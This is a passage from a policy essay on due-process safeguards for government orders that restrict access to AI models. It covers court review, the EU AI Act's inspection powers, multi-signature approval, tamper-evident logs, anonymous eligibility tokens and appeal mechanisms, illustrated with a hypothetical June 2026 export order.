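Published criteria let applicants check in advance whether they qualify, and let critics compare a refusal with the criteria. A deadline stops officials from refusing an application by never answering it. Moloney (2025) finds long delays, little transparency and limited court review in Entity List decisions. For a company whose rivals already have a model, a long delay can do as much harm as a refusal. The law should also specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. If the application then goes automatically to an outside reviewer, officials gain nothing by waiting.

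Of all these safeguards, notice with reasons probably has the firmest basis in American law. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling on the Pentagon's measures, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained when the government must give such notice. A judge weighs what the company stands to lose, the chance of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the burden of a better procedure. Before labelling an organisation a security risk, the government must normally tell it, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply in writing. Officials can act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but a general appeal to national security isn't enough to justify doing so.

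Anthropic learned the factual basis for its label only during the lawsuit. If it had seen the Pentagon's memo beforehand, it could have answered in one page that it cannot reach a model already running on military systems and that the department tests each new model before installing it.

Another case in August concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit appeals court held that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the Pentagon must now provide the unclassified basis for a proposed listing. Congress had meanwhile amended the statute, and the Pentagon had given its reasons when it published a new list in June (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Hesai was on that list too, but it now had reasons it could contest.

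Giving reasons for a decision also exposes plain mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American no-fly list. The government fought her lawsuit for years, partly by claiming state secrets, and the mistake came out only around the time of the trial in December 2013.

An appeal is independent only if the person deciding it doesn't work for whoever made the original decision. The person deciding the appeal must also be able to reverse the original decision, not just recommend a second look. Reports to the legislature are slower, but they can reveal patterns that no single appeal would. They should include the number of refusals and reversals as well as approvals.

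Finally, a restriction can be set to expire unless officials act to renew it. But renewal can easily become a formality. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. A renewal should require new evidence, or the approval of someone other than the official who wants it.

### Export orders and the courts

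Lin could examine the Pentagon's files because the Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency challenge its decisions in court. A judge can set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. The June letter to Anthropic came under the export-control act, which mostly removes this right. The U.S. Code exempts actions taken under that act from the procedure act's rules on public comment, hearings and court review, with exceptions for penalties. A company is therefore entitled to a hearing if Commerce wants to fine it for breaking an order, but not when it receives the order.

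One narrow route remains, called ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. The D.C. Circuit requires a challenger to show that no statute expressly rules out such review, that the claim cannot be brought any other way, and that the agency plainly broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The court repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Judges also give the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

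This would have mattered a great deal in a challenge to the June letter. The Harvard Law Review found it a stretch to call a model's reply an export. In an ordinary case, a judge would look for the best reading of the law and the government might well lose, but in an ultra vires case, a strained reading can survive unless a clear prohibition rules it out. The court also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim at all, and much of the dispute over what counts as an export depends on regulations. Constitutional claims, such as the ones Anthropic won before Lin, would serve an American company better. They would help a user in Brazil much less, because foreigners abroad generally cannot claim due process.

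One customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued and on 23 June asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Few lawsuits finish within 18 days, so an official can issue a legally doubtful order, withdraw it before a ruling and keep the power to issue another.

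Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, finds that a growing number of national-security measures fall under ordinary administrative law and that courts have become less willing to defer in this area, which gives some grounds for optimism. But judges can't ignore an exemption that Congress wrote into a statute. Congress would have to narrow it, perhaps only for orders that cut off a service the public already uses. The usual argument for keeping judges out of export decisions is that nobody can call back a machine after a mistaken ruling lets it leave the country. That argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off again within hours.

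### The EU's published powers

RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's powers, which are in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a time limit.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do so if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to give reasons for demanding access. A developer that refuses risks a fine, and can challenge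 the decision in the EU's courts.

Articles 91 and 92 let officials inspect a model but not choose its users. A separate article lets the Commission seek a model's restriction or withdrawal from the market, so Europe also has a way to limit access. Articles 91 and 92 do not help a user who loses access, because they concern only the developer and its regulator. The Commission is also a political body, and it has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026. The published text is an advantage over a letter without details, but it has not yet been tested in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

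### Three signatures out of five

Legal rules are slow to enforce, so some designers want the software itself to require several approvals, as in the proposals for multi-party keys in chips. Suppose a provider's system rejects any government order to suspend a hosted model for more than three days unless the order carries valid signatures from three of five people. The five are a Commerce official, the head of a federal laboratory, a judge, an inspector who reports to Congress, and a scientist chosen by professional societies.

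Suppose each of the five independently has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the power. The chance that at least three are willing is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

An official acting alone would be willing to approve an abuse 10% of the time, so the design makes abuse nearly 12 times less likely. But the five may not decide independently. A president could probably dismiss the Commerce official and the laboratory head. If those two sign whatever the president wants, and the president has the same 10% chance of wanting an abuse, the chance of abuse rises to about 2.8%. If the president can dismiss three of the five and they also comply, it returns to 10%, the same as with one official acting alone.

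The same three-of-five rule can block a necessary suspension. Suppose a jailbreak really is helping attackers, and each of the five holders independently has a 20% chance of being unreachable or unpersuaded. The suspension order will fall short of three signatures about 5.8% of the time. If two holders refuse every request on political grounds, the other three must all sign, and the order fails about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

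The law therefore has to specify in advance what happens in a deadlock. The restriction should lapse if millions of people already use the model and other models share its flaw. If a model is newly found to be able to design pathogens, it would be safer to keep that ability locked until three holders agree to release it.

A provider that wants to please an official can still close accounts on an unsigned request, whatever its software requires for a formal suspension. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid providers to carry out unsigned orders and protect those that refuse.

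### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. Anyone who saved yesterday's final hash can detect the change. If the operator arranges the entries in a tree, an outsider needs about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular order is among a million entries, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

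Such a log can also hold evidence of secret reasons. On the day of an order, officials publish a hash of their classified memo combined with a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the memo's contents. A judge with a security clearance who later receives the memo and the number can confirm that officials had written the memo by that day. This check would have been informative in the Pentagon case, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memo came after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify.

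A log doesn't show what was never entered in it, but web browsers have found a good way to enforce logging. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs for certificates, and Chrome came to reject new certificates without proof of logging. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that a Symantec company had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec first acknowledged 23 improper test certificates, then raised its count to over 2,600 after Google found more in the logs. AI providers could likewise refuse any government restriction that arrived without proof that it was in the log, which would let officials keep the reasons for a restriction secret but prevent them from hiding that it existed.

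### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Graded access creates lists of who is researching what. The cryptographer David Chaum published a method in the early 1980s that could avoid this. A biosafety board would check a virologist's certificate and stamp a token without seeing its number. The AI provider would later verify the stamp but could not tell whose token it was.

This example uses small numbers, but a real system would use numbers with hundreds of digits. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The board stamps a number by raising it to the 7th power, and keeps the 7 secret. Anyone can check a stamp by cubing it, because with these numbers cubing reverses the 7th power.

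1. The virologist chooses 5 as the token and 2 as a random disguise, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The board receives only the 7.
2. The board checks the certificate and stamps the number. 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The virologist divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise, which gives 14.
4. The provider receives the token 5 and the stamp 14. It calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the stamp is genuine.

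The board has seen 7 and 28, and the provider has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the virologist to the token, because a different disguise could have turned another token into the same 7. The provider keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one.

Anonymity makes misuse harder to stop. An approved user can give tokens to a friend, and a provider that discovers misuse doesn't know whom to ban. More elaborate versions give each user one lasting pseudonym per provider, so that a banned user stays banned. Investigators would still have no name, which might be acceptable for medium-risk questions about viral proteins but is harder to defend for help with a weapon. A researcher's requests, or the bank card that paid for the account, may also identify them. Tokens wouldn't help the virologist whose government cancelled their certificate for doubting the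 official account of an outbreak, because the board would refuse to stamp any tokens for them.

### Public registers and weaker switches

A public register could help people who don't know they have anything to appeal. For each restricted ability, it would give the reason in a sentence, the person or agency that ordered the restriction, and the date it ends. It should include restrictions that companies choose themselves, including those they would otherwise not disclose. An entry such as "writing exploits for web browsers" would give an attacker almost no help, but the register should leave out the phrases that trigger a filter, since those would help a lot.

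Engineers can also limit what a control is able to do. RUSI wants government access to follow information security principles such as least privilege, which means giving people only the access a task requires. It asks whether the 30 days in the June executive order are the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". For chips, O'Gara and colleagues want rules on what outsiders may learn from the hardware and how they may use that information.

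A provider could apply least privilege to its own emergency tool, giving it only the powers it needs. The tool might send hacking requests to an older model but have no setting for restricting users by nationality, opinion or named account. An official who wanted to single out a critic would then have to ask engineers to build a new feature, which would take time, and the engineers would know about it.

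### Appeals elsewhere

The constitutional duty to give notice and reasons binds governments, not private companies. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a reason when they remove a post or suspend an account and, unless the platform is very small, to handle complaints free of charge. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company.

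The European Commission says platforms have reversed about 30% of the decisions that users challenged through their internal systems. It also says outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

People appeal when they think they have a good case, and a platform can lose by failing to send the disputed post, so the outside bodies' rulings don't show that platforms get half their decisions wrong. Those rulings also don't bind the platform. The 30% figure is more convincing because the companies themselves changed those decisions after a complaint. If AI providers make mistakes at anything like that rate, many of the people they refuse would gain access on appeal. The comparison is limited because wrongly restoring a post usually does less harm than wrongly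 giving someone access to advanced virology, and far fewer people are competent to judge virology cases.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret American court that approves wiretaps in intelligence cases, mostly hears one side. From 1979 to 2012, it refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That figure makes the court look more passive than it was, because it often asked for changes first. Its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially. Still, nobody in the courtroom spoke for the target. An appeals body for AI access should hear from the refused person, or from a security-cleared lawyer acting for them where the evidence is secret.

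### The proposals of 2026

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

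The letter asks for very little, which is probably why so many groups could sign it. Publication would help outsiders check the government's decisions, but a company that was denied trusted partner status would still have nobody to appeal to.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform, which might include running a power grid. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

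Liu argues that the centres have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. That makes them independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. The standards institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. The plan would probably be good at catching technical mistakes, but it would do less about favouritism unless the assessors could report a disagreement to Congress.

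RUSI's main proposal is standards shared across companies and countries. At present each developer negotiates with the government alone, and one that has just been labelled a security risk is poorly placed to refuse its demands. RUSI concedes that a standard would not remove government pressure, but a developer could point to terms that its competitors also follow.

The most obvious objection officials could raise to all these plans is that some information must stay secret. The joint letter accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. Those parts can be separated from the rest, as in a report on export controls that the U.S. Code already requires in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. In the Pentagon case, the government eventually filed all of its reasons on the court's public docket, so secrecy can't explain why it hadn't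 shown them to Anthropic earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI oversight with bank regulation, in which outside auditors know how the regulator defines a violation. This comparison supports publishing the rules, but not the hacking tests.

Standards also take time to develop, and models change within months. RUSI proposes starting with basic disclosure, a shared vocabulary and published criteria for reviews and trusted partners, and adding formal standards later. Officials could publish criteria in a few weeks, since they must already be using some. Liu acknowledges that outside assessment takes time and money, but says the research centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff. Appeals would be a new expense. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform pays the outside body's fees if the user wins, which gives it a reason to avoid careless refusals.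 A small AI developer might struggle to pay those fees, so a legislature could limit the duty to large providers.

### The June order under these safeguards

If Congress had enacted these safeguards before June 2026, one official could have suspended a dangerous ability for 72 hours, but would have had to give written reasons. Three of the five holders could then have extended the suspension by 14 days.

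| Date | What happened | What the safeguards would require |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter without details barred foreigners from two models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone | Commerce suspends only the hacking ability in question, for all nationalities, gives its reasons and logs the order |
| 13–14 June | Both models were offline | Anthropic replies in writing, and an outside laboratory repeats the test on other companies' models |
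| Monday 15 June, 5:21 p.m. | Both models were offline | The suspension ends unless three holders sign |
| 26 June | Officials chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 | Applicants qualify under published criteria and can appeal |
| Monday 29 June | Both models were still offline for most users | Any extension ends unless three holders renew it |

The biggest change would probably come on the first evening. Fable 5 already redirected blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could have redirected more hacking requests there and left everything else running, which would have let the hospital manager in Brazil keep the scheduling system.

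The written reasons would also have forced an early test of the facts. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, giving the government's side, called the bypass a serious danger that could make a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. A laboratory could have checked this claim over the weekend by giving the same prompts to GPT-5.5. Just Security argued at the time that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models had the same problem.

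The holders would also need a standard for judging the laboratory's results, and could use the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed. The scale scores what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Someone other than Anthropic would have to do the scoring, because the company wrote the scale and wanted its model back.

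If three holders had believed Sacks, the suspension could have lasted about as long as it did. Users would have gained a narrower restriction and a record of who signed it, but they would not have regained access any sooner. The safeguards would also have done little about OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, because OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order. Congress could require officials to log such requests too, but the log would still miss hints made by telephone. It would also miss the method Lin described in the Pentagon case, in which a department punishes a contractor by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts.

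The case for letting one official act first depends on what a delay would cost. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, H the extra damage it would do each day, and C the daily cost to users of a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary. Suspending first is cheaper in expectation when:

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that suspending an ability over a false alarm costs $50 million a day (C), and that leaving it available during a real threat causes $1 billion of harm a day (H). An official should then suspend it if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%, even if the alarm is probably false. A rule requiring three days' notice first would cost $3 billion if the threat were real.

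The same formula shows why the suspension shouldn't continue by default. If the weekend's tests reduce p to 1%, the expected damage from restoring access is $10 million a day, while the expected cost of keeping the ability suspended is $49.5 million. H includes only damage that attackers couldn't do with another model. If GPT-5.5 would help them just as much, H is close to zero and the suspension isn't worth its cost, even if the attackers are real.

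All of these figures are invented, and an official who wanted to punish a company could invent worse ones. The official could also issue a new 72-hour suspension each time the last one expired. The law should therefore require three signatures for any further suspension based on the same evidence. A judge could compare the two memos to tell whether the second merely repeated the first.
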